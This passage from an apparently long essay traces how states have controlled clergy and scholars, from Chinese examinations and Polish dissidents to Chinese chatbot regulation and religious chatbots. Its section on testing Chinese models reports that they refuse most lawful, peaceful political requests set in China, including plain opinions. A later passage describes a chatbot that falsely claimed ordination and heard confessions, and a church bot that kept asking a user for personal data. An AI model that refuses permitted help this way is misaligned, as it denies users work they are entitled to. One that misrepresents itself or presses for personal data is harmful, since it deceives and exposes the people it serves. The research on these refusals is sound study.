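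The officials themselves became less safe. Chen, Fan and Huang (2023), in *Noble No More*, traced the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644. As the examinations brought more commoners into government, members of the elite became more likely to be purged outside the law, and they died younger. Chen and colleagues argue that the nobility had restrained emperors and that the examinations removed this protection from everyone. An examination graduate was easier to replace than a nobleman with relatives, land and sometimes soldiers, because thousands of other men wanted the same degree.

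If the state kept educated men quiet by offering them posts, fairer examinations should have reduced unrest, and ending the examinations should have increased it. Some evidence supports both predictions. *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* examines reforms of the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) that made examination papers anonymous and stopped local officials from recommending candidates. After the reforms, more commoners passed in prefectures with prominent families, where favouritism had been more likely, and there was less unrest there than a comparison with other prefectures would predict.

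The government abolished the examinations in 1905, and the dynasty fell after the uprisings of 1911. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) studies the connection by comparing 262 prefectures, each of which had a quota for entry-level candidates. Where the quota had been larger relative to the population, people were more likely to join revolutionary groups after 1905, and there were more uprisings in 1911. Bai and Jia think the most likely reason is that more men in these places had lost their route to a career. Prefectures with large quotas probably also had more educated people who knew each other, which would help any movement. Bai and Jia tried to account for such differences by using the number of small rivers in a prefecture to predict its quota, and the result held. Students who had been to Japan also contributed to the revolution, so new ideas mattered as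 well as lost careers.

The two readings are compatible, because the first concerns what an official could do while he held a post and Huang's concerns where he could go after losing it. Scholar-officials could sometimes restrain an emperor, but only from inside the government, and he could dismiss them. A dismissed official often had family land and his neighbours' respect, but no bishopric, endowed college or foreign city to take him in. Some tried to create such a refuge. Gu Xiancheng, who lost his post in 1594, reopened the private Donglin Academy in his home town ten years later, and critics of the government met there to lecture and talk politics. In 1625 the eunuch Wei Zhongxian, who controlled the court, had the academy torn down and several of its allies tortured to death.

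### Clergy online

The Communist Party, which took power in 1949, allowed even less remonstrance. In 1956 and 1957 it invited intellectuals to criticise its work, then punished more than half a million people as "rightists". In 1961 the historian Wu Han finished a play about Hai Rui's dismissal. Four years later the critic Yao Wenyuan attacked it as a veiled defence of Peng Dehuai, a marshal whom Mao Zedong had purged for criticising him. Yao's article helped start the Cultural Revolution. Wu died in custody, and Red Guards destroyed Hai Rui's tomb.

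The Party also took over the emperors' supervision of clergy. Imperial governments issued ordination certificates to monks. Today the state recognises Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism, and supervises each through official associations. The *宗教教职人员管理办法*, or Measures for the Administration of Religious Clergy, requires clergy to support the Party's leadership and the socialist system, and to guide believers to be patriotic and obey the law. When a priest endorses the government, his congregation therefore learns very little about what he thinks.

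In September 2025 the National Religious Affairs Administration issued a code for the clergy's conduct online. *Holy Firewalls* (Zhu 2025) translates its 18 articles. The second and third repeat the duty of loyalty and add that clergy should promote the "Sinicization" of religion, which in practice means fitting doctrine and worship to Chinese culture and the Party's aims. Clergy may preach or teach online only through websites, apps and forums that official religious bodies run under a government licence. They may not use livestreams, short videos, online meetings or chat groups to preach, hold services, chant scriptures or baptise people. The code also forbids them to use the internet to spread religious ideas to minors or to raise money. It covers their activity on foreign platforms too.

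The National Religious Affairs Administration's *互联网宗教信息服务管理办法* (Measures for the Administration of Internet Religious Information Services) require a licence applicant to be a legally established organisation in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge. The applicant must also employ reviewers who know the state's religious policy, so a sermon on a licensed site has usually been checked by someone whose job is to spot political problems.

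Officials presented the code as a remedy for greed and fraud, and some fraud had occurred. *Nation issues online conduct rules for clergy* (Li, 2025) reports that two people in Sichuan had bought robes and posed as monks to collect money on livestreams. The authorities were also investigating the former abbot of the Shaolin Temple over claims that he had embezzled temple funds. But the article also notes that some monks had gained millions of followers with videos of their daily lives. Such a monk has an audience that no official association gave him, and can earn income by asking for gifts. The code takes away both, whether or not he is a fraud. Clergy who break it and refuse to correct themselves face legal penalties, and in serious cases can lose their clerical status.

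Reports differ on what the code says about AI. In his commentary, Zhu says that clergy may not use generative AI to produce or spread any religious content. His translation of Article 16 is narrower. It requires clergy to use such products lawfully and bars them from using AI to preach or to produce and spread illegal information. Luo (2025), in *China Issues Regulations on Online Conduct of Religious Clergy*, mentions only a duty of lawful and appropriate use. The administration's own explanation, in Cui (2025), *NARA Explains Regulations on Online Conduct of Religious Clergy*, lists AI proselytising among the forbidden activities. Most likely, a priest may use a chatbot to translate a letter but may not build one that explains the Gospels to strangers.

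The code binds clergy but not technology companies, so a believer can still ask a commercial chatbot a religious question. AsiaNews' *China planning algorithm to control religions vs Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes a plan to shape the answers, published in the administration's magazine by two academics at Southeast University in Nanjing. Their new research centre intends to write standard questions and answers on sensitive religious topics, "based on a unified political position and ideological orientation", and to have developers train language models on them. It also wants platforms to use AI to judge the meaning of religious posts instead of searching for banned words. The academics say this would make up for a shortage of trained local staff and make standards uniform nationwide.

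This is still a proposal, but it would avoid the trouble the caliph al-Ma'mun had in making scholars submit one at a time. By retraining a chatbot once, a company can change what it tells every user about, for instance, the pope's right to appoint bishops. Clergy would keep their posts, but believers who asked the chatbot instead would get the administration's answer.

### Rules for chatbots

China already regulates what chatbots may say on any subject. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023 with the approval of six other agencies, including the police and education ministries. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt. Article 4 requires services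 to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national and civic virtues, and bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans content promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, pornography and false information, which many other countries restrict in some form.

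A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In early 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document explaining how to test a model. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and testers must find at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers acceptable. The company also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled. A third set of at least 500 contains questions the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

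Because of the third set, a chatbot has to give acceptable answers about the political system, much as an examination candidate had to write acceptable essays on Mencius. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot silent about politics.

The newest rules cover AI companions and similar products. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026) reports that they apply to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. The rules are largely meant to protect people from dependence and manipulation. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports that an earlier draft also banned content involving illegal religious activities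 and required training data to reflect socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture. The draft required a security assessment for any service with more than a million registered users, or 100,000 active in a month. A chatbot that comforts lonely people and remembers their troubles does some of the work of a confessor, so it could gain a kind of following that search engines never had.

### Testing Chinese models on politics

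If these rules work as intended, Chinese models should treat politics in China differently from politics elsewhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* with 216 political requests, all for help with lawful and peaceful activities. They wrote three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Half the requests were for help organising other people, and half were only for help expressing an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

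In English, these four refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set abroad and 28.5 per cent of those set in the invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

The models also refused more often when a request involved organising people, turning down 59.7 per cent of those requests and 32.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion. Organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposition to the government raised it by 15. Even when the activity supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6 per cent for opinions to 53.7 per cent for organising. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring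 people together. A government that fears coordination has reason to dislike any gathering it did not call, since people who have learned to organise a march in its favour could organise one against it.

But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three did so without refusing and correctly labelled 95 per cent of this criticism as not mobilising anyone. So the models can tell criticism from mobilisation but often refuse to help with either. Liu and colleagues point out that rulers tolerate some criticism because they learn from it about corruption and failing policies. The emperors kept censors partly for this reason. A chatbot that will not help a citizen write a complaint also deprives the government of information.

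In Chinese, the effect of organising was about the same, but the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 points smaller. The models neither refused nor helped in 23 per cent of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English. Instead, they referred users to official channels or gave heavily qualified advice. Counting only outright refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. The requirement to answer some political questions may have encouraged such answers, although the experiment could not show this.

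Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused these patterns. When they compared Chinese and American models on harmful political and non-political requests, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion, and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models. American models also refused 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Concern for users could explain part of both gaps, since organising even a friendly march in China can get a person arrested. That concern less easily explains why a model would refuse 86 per cent of the time, including many requests that merely express an opinion.

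Two smaller pieces of evidence support the main result. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025 and found that the persecution of intellectuals was among the topics DeepSeek refused most often in both English and Chinese. OpenAI's moderation filter also flagged Chinese topics such as the one-child policy, so not every refusal about China comes from Chinese censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, though some apparent refusals occurred only because the model lacked information about the person. All these tests concern politics, and much less is known about how Chinese models answer believers' questions about doctrine.

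Whether a Chinese model's restrictions apply outside China depends on where the company put them. Some of the refusals that Liu and colleagues counted came from filters on companies' own servers; Qwen's service sometimes returned an error from a data inspection system. A Western company that runs Qwen's weights itself avoids that filter but keeps any restrictions that came from training. The study included two small open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, which together refused 36.8 per cent of requests about China and 22.2 per cent of those about other countries. This suggests that some of the difference remains without the server filters, but the combined figures do not show how much of it came from the Chinese model.

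Retraining can remove at least part of the remaining censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further on tens of thousands of questions about subjects censored in China. The company reported that the new version answered these questions and reasoned about as well as the original. People in China who use DeepSeek's own app still get the version that Chinese law allows.

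## Universities and dissident intellectuals from Paris to Poland

When a Chinese emperor dismissed a scholar-official, the official usually had no other institution to join, whereas scholars in thirteenth-century Europe had several. A university was then a guild of masters and students that held classes mostly in rented rooms and borrowed churches. It owned so little that it could move to another town, and scholars in Italy and England had already threatened to do so.

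### The Paris strike of 1229

In February 1229 some theology students drinking in a village just outside Paris refused to pay a bill they thought was too high. They fought with the tavern keeper, and his neighbours chased them off. The next day other students came with swords and clubs and terrorised the village. Blanche of Castile, who was ruling France for her young son Louis IX, sent the provost, the royal officer who kept order in Paris. His men killed several innocent students.

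The masters stopped teaching at once and appealed to the queen, without success. On 27 March their 21 elected representatives decreed that unless the university received redress within a month of Easter, no one was to study or teach in the city or its diocese for six years, according to Gorochov's *The Great Dispersion of the University of Paris* (2018). The authorities did not reply, and in April most of the masters left. Students generally followed their own master, so whole schools moved together to Orléans, Angers, Oxford and elsewhere. In July Henry III of England invited the whole university to his kingdom. Some teaching continued in Paris because the cathedral's theologians and the friars ignored the strike, but the French crown had lost most of its best-known scholars, some of them to a rival king.

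The pope also wanted the university back, because it trained many of the Church's theologians. On 13 April 1231 Gregory IX, in *Statutes of Gregory IX for the University of Paris 1231*, let the masters and students make their own rules about lectures and dress and expel anyone who broke them. They could suspend lectures if someone killed or maimed one of them and did not make amends within 15 days, or immediately if someone unlawfully imprisoned a member. The chancellor, the bishop's officer who licensed new teachers, now had to consult the masters of theology before licensing anyone and could no longer demand an oath of obedience or a fee.

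The university benefited from having two patrons, the king and the pope. Its immediate opponents were the provost, who answered to the king, and the chancellor, who answered to the bishop. King Philip II exempted scholars from the provost's justice in 1200, and the pope protected them from the chancellor in 1231. When either patron's men mistreated the scholars, they could appeal to the other patron, and neither patron could destroy the university without losing something he valued.

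In return for the pope's protection, the masters had to accept his control. Gregory banned certain books on natural philosophy until they were purged of error, and he told theologians to dispute only questions that theological books could settle. In the 1250s Pope Alexander IV made the masters accept the friars as colleagues, even though the friars had taught through the strike. The masters' privileges did not make them brave, either. In 1431, when the English held Paris, the university's theologians condemned Joan of Arc's visions.

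The arrangement also depended on the king and the pope being fairly evenly matched. In the fifteenth century French kings gained more control over the Church in France. They placed the university under their own high court in 1446, and in 1499 Louis XII ended its right to strike. By then Europe had dozens of universities, so a threat to leave Paris was less frightening.

### Göttingen and Dreyfus

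The Paris masters went on strike to protect themselves. In the nineteenth century, professors and writers began to claim a right to judge how the state treated other people.

Ernst August became king of Hanover in 1837, set aside its constitution of 1833 and told officials that their oaths to it no longer counted. Gregory VII had released people from their oaths to weaken a king, but Ernst August did it to remove a restraint on himself. Seven professors at the University of Göttingen, including the historian Friedrich Dahlmann, the physicist Wilhelm Weber and the brothers Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm, wrote to the university's governors that they still felt bound by their oaths. They argued that they could not teach students honestly if students saw them treat their oaths as a game.

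Students copied the letter by hand and sent it all over Germany. In December the king dismissed all seven and banished three of them. He did not restore the constitution. But Germany had about forty states, and supporters in some raised money to replace the professors' salaries. Within a few years most had posts at other German universities, and four sat in the national parliament that met at Frankfurt in 1848. Like the Paris masters, they could risk defying one ruler because others would employ them.

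In 1894 a French court martial convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of spying for Germany, mainly because of the handwriting on a note. An intelligence officer later found that the handwriting matched that of another man, Ferdinand Esterhazy, but a court martial acquitted Esterhazy in January 1898. Two days later the novelist Émile Zola published "J'accuse", an open letter that accused generals by name of covering up the wrongful conviction. He wanted the government to sue him for libel so that his lawyers could present the evidence in open court.

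The next day the newspaper that had published Zola began printing petitions for a new trial, with the signatories' degrees and posts after their names. Opponents mocked them as "intellectuals", and the word stuck. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière objected that knowing Tibetan gave a professor no right to govern other people. He had a point, but the case depended largely on a piece of handwriting, and at Zola's trial specialists in old manuscripts testified that it was Esterhazy's. Other experts could check their findings. Zola lacked their expertise but reached a huge readership that they could not.

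Zola lost the trial and fled to England. That August the army discovered that one of its officers had forged evidence against Dreyfus. A second court martial convicted Dreyfus anyway in 1899, the president pardoned him, and France's highest appeal court cleared him in 1906. Educated opinion was divided, and more than twenty of the forty members of the French Academy joined a league that opposed Dreyfus's supporters.

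### Benda's charge and the German universities in 1933

The essayist Julien Benda, who had defended Dreyfus, argued in *The Treason of the Intellectuals* (1927) that his fellow intellectuals had since abandoned their purpose. His French title calls them *clercs*, an old word for both clergy and scholars. In his view, such people had once upheld justice and reason against the passions of the crowd. They had rarely stopped wars or massacres, but they had kept people from thinking that these were good. He thought modern writers and professors had instead used their talents to serve nation, race or class, and taught people to be proud of their hatreds.

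Events at German universities soon provided strong evidence for Benda's argument. On 7 April 1933 Hitler's government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included professors. Nearly a fifth of university teachers lost their posts under the Nazis, most of them because they were Jewish or had Jewish relatives. The physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Göttingen, was exempt as a war veteran but resigned in protest. Forty-two of his colleagues signed a statement calling his resignation an act of sabotage, at the same university where seven professors had joined the protest of 1837. In November about 900 university teachers signed a declaration of support for Hitler.

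The professors were poorly placed to resist the Nazis. The state paid them and confirmed their appointments. In 1837 a dismissed professor could move to another German state, but by the spring of 1933 the Nazis controlled all of them. Scholars could still go abroad, and British academics set up a fund in May to help them, but those who left could no longer act as a check on the government. The universities could not count on their students either. Nazi students had controlled the national student union since 1931, and in May 1933 students organised book burnings. Many professors also shared much of the new government's nationalism, and each dismissal opened a post for someone else.

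Benda's remedy would probably not have helped. He wanted intellectuals to stand above politics, and many German professors thought they already did. They considered opposing a lawful government beneath a scholar, which made it easier to stay silent when the government dismissed their fellow professors. The French writer Paul Nizan had objected in 1932 that philosophers who claimed to be above politics in effect defended whoever was in power. Benda himself broke his own principles in 1949 by defending the verdict in the show trial of László Rajk, a Hungarian minister whose communist colleagues had him executed on invented charges.

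### Poland before 1976

Polish professors were state employees too, and the communist government had already shown that it could defeat them. When students protested against censorship in March 1968, the police beat them, and the Party ran an antisemitic campaign and dismissed well-known professors. Few workers supported the students. In December 1970 shipyard workers on the Baltic coast struck over food prices, and most intellectuals said nothing, even when soldiers and police shot more than forty people dead.

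The Catholic Church was much better protected, even though the government had confiscated most of its land in 1950 and interned its head, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, from 1953 to 1956. Parishes could live on believers' gifts, the pope appointed the bishops (though the state could object to candidates), and almost all Poles had been baptised. The Church also had its own university, in Lublin. Wyszyński used this strength mainly to secure the Church's freedom to worship and teach. He distrusted the secular left, and many on the left saw the Church as a relic with a history of intolerance.

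### The Workers' Defence Committee and the Flying University

In June 1976 the Polish government announced steep rises in food prices. Workers struck in Radom, at the Ursus tractor factory near Warsaw and elsewhere. The government withdrew the increases within a day, but then punished the strikers. Police made arrested workers run between lines of men with truncheons, courts jailed some of them, and factories dismissed many more.

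In September 1976 fourteen people founded the Workers' Defence Committee, known by its Polish initials as KOR. They included the novelist Jerzy Andrzejewski, the 87-year-old economist Edward Lipiński and an elderly priest, Jan Zieja. Volunteers waited outside courtrooms, wrote down what the defendants' families needed, and came back with money, doctors and lawyers. KOR's members published their names, addresses and telephone numbers. This made them easy to arrest, but it also let workers reach them and made it hard for the government to portray them as a conspiracy. In July 1977 the government declared an amnesty and released the workers still in prison, along with KOR members it had arrested that spring.

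KOR's aid won workers' trust, which appeals to them had not done. KOR's supporters then used that trust to spread information. From 1977 they produced *Robotnik* ("The Worker"), a paper with advice on organising at work and reports on strikes that the official press ignored. The publishing house NOWa printed banned books on duplicators. Polish printers had to hide their paper, ink and machines from a single national police force, whereas Luther's printers had worked in cities whose governments often tolerated them.

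In 1978 Polish scholars began holding unofficial courses on history, literature and economics in private flats. The courses were nicknamed the Flying University, after secret classes held under Russian rule in the 1880s, which Marie Curie had attended. Each flat held only a few dozen people. In 1979 gangs of pro-government students broke up lectures and beat some of those present. In Kraków the archbishop, Karol Wojtyła, let lecturers use Church buildings, which the police were less willing to raid.

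The Church and the secular opposition had been moving closer together for several years. Catholic journals published writers the state press would not print, and in 1977 KOR members held a hunger strike in a Warsaw church to demand the prisoners' release. That year the historian Adam Michnik, a KOR member, published *The Church and the Left*. He told secular readers that the Church now defended everyone's rights, and that their old hostility to it had helped the Party.

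### From the papal visit to the Gdańsk shipyard

In October 1978 the cardinals elected Wojtyła pope, as John Paul II, and he visited Poland the following June. Millions of people came to see him, and Church volunteers kept order instead of the police. Although he did not call for resistance, people who had privately doubted the government could now see how many others had turned out for someone outside it, and that they could organise a crowd of that size themselves.

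On 14 August 1980 workers at the Lenin shipyard in Gdańsk struck because the management had dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator who belonged to a small illegal union. Bogdan Borusewicz, a KOR member, had planned the strike, and Lech Wałęsa, an electrician, soon led it. When other workplaces joined, the strikers formed a joint committee with 21 demands, beginning with free trade unions. In 1970 the workers had marched into the streets, where soldiers could shoot them, but this time they stayed inside the yards. KOR telephoned news of the strike to Western journalists, and Western radio stations broadcast it back into Poland.

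Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic editor, and Bronisław Geremek, a historian of the poor of medieval Paris, arrived with a letter of support, and Wałęsa asked them to stay and help. They assembled experts who knew the law and could spot traps in government drafts. Several of the experts thought the Party would never accept an independent union and considered settling for reform of the official ones, but the workers refused. On 31 August the government signed an agreement, and the new union, Solidarity, soon had nearly ten million members in a country of about 36 million.

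The Church hierarchy was more cautious. On 26 August Wyszyński preached a sermon calling for calm, and state television broadcast a shortened version in the hope of ending the strike. The strikers admired him and had hung the pope's portrait on the shipyard gate, but they stayed on strike. They were ready to ignore their clergy's advice when it conflicted with what they wanted. As in the tobacco protest in Iran, people followed the clergy when they already agreed with the advice.

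### Martial law and the Round Table

On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law. His government interned thousands of people and banned Solidarity the next year. Józef Glemp, who had succeeded Wyszyński, begged Poles not to fight one another, and state radio repeated his sermon. Many in Solidarity thought he was timid. Glemp may have prevented a massacre, but he also made it easier for Jaruzelski to enforce martial law.

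The parishes gave the opposition a place to meet, which was what it needed most at this point. They distributed food, medicine and money from abroad to prisoners' families. Actors who refused to appear on state television performed in churches, and academics lectured there. In Warsaw, thousands attended the monthly masses that the priest Jerzy Popiełuszko held for the country. In October 1984 secret police officers kidnapped and killed him. After a huge public outcry, the government put four of its own officers on trial, which it had not done when workers were killed, and a court convicted them.

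Each group had something that the others could not easily provide. The workers could stop production. The intellectuals could write, publish, negotiate and explain the strikes to foreigners. The Church had thousands of buildings, a weekly audience and a head in Rome, and it could speak to both sides. When new strikes in 1988 persuaded the government to talk, a bishop sat in on the first meeting between Wałęsa and the interior minister, and clergy attended the private sessions that rescued the later negotiations.

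The Round Table talks ran from February to April 1989. The government legalised Solidarity again and allowed free elections for 35 per cent of the seats in the lower house and for all 100 in a new Senate. In June Solidarity won every lower-house seat it could contest and 99 seats in the Senate. Mazowiecki became prime minister that summer.

Communist rule in Poland also ended because the country was deep in debt, its shops were half empty, and Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not save the government. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 gathered fewer than 2,000 signatories over twelve years, the Church was weaker and there was no mass union, yet communist rule ended there in November 1989 as well. So the Polish alliance cannot explain why communism fell in 1989, though it helps to explain why Poland had a union of millions in 1980 and why the opposition survived martial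 law with leaders the government could negotiate with.

The Church and its intellectual allies also wanted different things. After the Communist Party lost power, the Church used its prestige to get religious instruction into state schools in 1990 and a strict abortion law passed in 1993, despite protests from many people who had once sheltered in its buildings.

### Do universities cause protest?

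Dahlum and Wig (2020), in *Chaos on Campus*, tested whether universities make protest more likely in general. They mapped universities and protests in 62 countries in Africa and Central America from 1991 to 2016, and followed squares of territory over time, as Grzymala-Busse did in her study of papal conflict. After a square gained a university, protest there rose compared with squares that had not gained one. Protests in places with universities were also more likely to concern democracy and human rights, and university-related protests were more likely in dictatorships.

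Dahlum and Wig found no sign that towns were already becoming restless before governments put universities there. Journalists may notice more of the protests in university towns, which is harder to rule out. The results also come from only two regions, and a protest doesn't necessarily check a ruler, who can ignore it.

An earlier study, Dahlum and Wig (2018), matched more than 600,000 survey respondents in Africa to protest records and found more protest where people were better educated. They then used the locations of colonial-era Christian missions to predict education today, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz to predict where there were printing presses. This method is open to doubt because missions also left churches, which the Polish case suggests can help people organise whatever their schooling.

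The subjects a university teaches may also matter. Weidmann and Rulis (2025), in *Activist disciplines*, found that in autocracies protest was more likely in cities with institutions focused on the arts and humanities. They suggest that these subjects attract more progressive students and deal more often with sensitive questions. But a campus makes it easier to gather a crowd for a government as well as against it. *Universities and Pro-government Mobilization in Autocratic Regimes* describes governments that set up loyal student organisations and reward members with a better chance of a public-sector career. The Polish students who beat up lecturers in 1979 and the German students who burned books fit this pattern.

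### University autonomy today

The Academic Freedom Index (2026) covers 179 countries and combines the judgements of 2,357 experts. Between 2015 and 2025 academic freedom declined substantially in 50 countries and improved in nine. The index's measure of universities' ability to govern themselves fell in 43 countries and rose in 11.

Countries with more autonomous universities also gave individual scholars more freedom to research and teach, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers who compiled the index cite this against critics who say that self-governing universities silence conservative or unorthodox scholars. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because experts who think well of a country may rate it highly on both questions, and they could easily miss a scholar who keeps quiet for fear of colleagues. Still, the correlation suggests that scholars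 are rarely free in countries where the state controls universities.

The United States' score for university autonomy fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Scores in Hungary, India and Turkey also fell, but over longer periods. The American decline began with actions by state governments and became much steeper in 2025, when the federal government began using research money to influence how universities were run.

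In April 2025 the Trump administration, citing antisemitism on campus, demanded changes to Harvard's governance and policies. Harvard refused, and the government froze and then terminated its research grants. In September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation and restored more than $2.6 billion. She found that the research had little to do with discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*).

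The government appealed, and the two sides argued the case in Boston in October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), the government's lawyer now said little about antisemitism. He argued that grants are contracts, that their terms let the government end them for any policy reason, and that only a special court for claims against the government could hear the dispute. Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted an order to stop the government from punishing it for protected speech, not a refund, and that the claims court could not give such an order. The judges seemed sceptical of the government, and one remarked that it had not investigated or made any findings.

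Her remark concerned Title VI, the civil rights law that forbids discrimination by institutions that take federal money. Few people dispute that a government may attach such conditions to its grants, but Title VI requires it to establish a violation before it cuts off the money. If officials could skip that step by calling the matter a contract dispute, they could threaten a university's funding over almost anything it said. The government has also pressured Harvard by trying to stop it from enrolling international students, and the same judges heard a second appeal that week over that attempt (Moody, 2026, *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*).

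Harvard could appeal to the courts, much as the Paris masters had appealed to the pope, and with an endowment of more than $50 billion it could afford to wait for a ruling. Columbia University had less money to fall back on. After the government cancelled $400 million of its grants, Columbia agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $200 million and accept outside monitoring to get most of the grants back.

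## Religious chatbots and the authority of clergy

Clergy now face competition because believers can take their questions to a chatbot instead. Shaza Nasheha, a 37-year-old Muslim in Singapore, often asks ChatGPT to explain Islamic concepts, according to The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026). Religious questions make up roughly 5 per cent of one public collection of millions of chatbot conversations.

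### How a religious chatbot works

The simplest religious chatbot is a general language model with a page of instructions. A developer might tell it to speak as a kindly parish priest, quote one translation of the Bible and urge anyone in danger to call for help. Everything else in its answers comes from the model's original training, so the developer may not know in advance what it will say about subjects the instructions don't cover, such as hell.

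More ambitious services add a library of approved texts. The operator cuts the texts into short passages, and software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a woman asks whether she may miss Mass to look after a sick child, the software turns her question into numbers too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and instructs the model to answer from those passages and cite them. An operator can also retrain the model on its own texts or check the finished answers. Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches, describes such guardrails and monitoring as a "harness" that keeps a chatbot "theologically aligned".

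Several parties have therefore influenced the answer the woman received, while she controls only her question. The AI company that trained the model decided how it handles disputed subjects, and may change this later. The operator chose the library and wrote the instructions. Clergy may have helped select and label the texts, work that an essay for the SSRC, an American research council, says users seldom see.

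Choosing which texts a religious chatbot draws on is a doctrinal decision, even when the reasons are practical. Developers at Kyoto University (2026) based a Christian chatbot on Luther's Small Catechism and a Westminster catechism because these were written for teaching beginners and were easy for a chatbot to handle. They plan to add Catholic and Orthodox texts. Until they do, someone who asks how many sacraments there are will probably be told two, whereas a chatbot using Catholic texts would say seven.

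### A general chatbot, a Catholic start-up and a Nigerian church

General chatbots tend to leave religion out of their answers. CEFE-AI, a research group from several faith-based universities, asked 27 models 150 questions about problems such as grief, relationships and morality. The models mentioned religion in only 5 to 16 per cent of their answers, although people the group surveyed thought religious ideas were relevant in 45 to 59 per cent of cases. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) adds that when people asked about conversion, the models steered them towards some faiths and away from others, favouring Catholicism, for example, over the Jehovah's Witnesses.

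The gap's size depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. The selection instructions in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) exclude any question that uses religious language and keep only those where religion probably ought to be part of the answer. A chatbot that doesn't know a user's faith also has a good reason not to assume one. Still, someone who tells a chatbot that life feels meaningless may get self-help advice and no suggestion to see a priest or an imam. Clergy can lose people this way even if the chatbot never argues against religion.

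Magisterium AI answers from a curated library of Catholic doctrine and scholarship. Longbeard, the start-up that runs it, uses robots to scan old books and manuscripts near the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Its head, Matthew Harvey Sanders, says the service has millions of users in 190 countries, and hopes that Pope Leo will see the company as "his soldiers". But no bishop appointed Sanders, and the pope cannot dismiss him. The Church has power over Longbeard mainly because Catholics would have little reason to use the service if the pope condemned it. Longbeard in turn influences which of the Church's texts people read. In 2018, for instance, Pope Francis changed the catechism to reject the death penalty in all cases, so an answer on that subject depends on whether the software finds the new passage or an older one.

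The Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church founded in Nigeria, has nine million members, according to Religion Unplugged's *God In The Algorithm*. In February 2025 it launched its own chatbot, "Apostle Stephen". The church's *Learn More About Stephen* reports more than 1.2 million users and five million answers. The church designed the bot to answer from its doctrines and the teachings of its leader, Pastor Enoch Adeboye. Users can ask what Adeboye thinks about marrying a woman who cannot cook, or how to pay their tithes. The church promises that the bot will never tell anyone to bathe naked in the lagoon five times to be healed, because that would contradict the church's beliefs.

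A church-run bot also gives its operator information about its users. When a researcher writing for Asia Times (2026) asked the chatbot Apostle Stephen about congregations in Coventry, it requested his name, email address and phone number, and kept repeating the request after he declined. A parish priest also learns a good deal about his congregation, but he doesn't automatically pass that information to headquarters.

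The chatbot Apostle Stephen may change the balance of power within the church more than between the church and outsiders. Users generated over 171,000 sermons with it in one year, many of them for new preachers. A preacher who once had to work out what a text meant can now get an interpretation that headquarters has approved. This further centralises an already centralised clergy. That could help its head resist a government, but a government that won him over would also gain influence over the chatbot. AskKumuyi, which belongs to another Nigerian church, keeps even more closely to its pastor's teachings. When Church Times Nigeria tested it by asking whether Kumuyi's children were also pastors, it replied that its expertise was in his Bible teachings (*Pastor Kumuyi on AI…gets over 40,000 users answers over 330k questions*).

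None of these services can perform a sacrament. In 2024 the American organisation Catholic Answers launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which heard confessions, pronounced absolution and claimed to have been ordained in Rome. After an outcry, Catholic Answers removed the title within two days and presented the character as a layman. Gregory VII's power over Henry IV depended on absolution that only a priest could give, and a company cannot provide such absolution just by building a better model.

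### State muftis and machine fatwas

Muslim scholars have no such sacraments to withhold, so their authority depends more on the answers they give. Several Middle Eastern governments began experimenting with automating those answers before ChatGPT existed. In 2019, Dubai's Islamic affairs department set up Virtual Ifta, a programme to generate fatwas with AI. According to Pimentel's *Chat GPMufti*, the government dropped the programme within two years because it had become more interested in AI for business.

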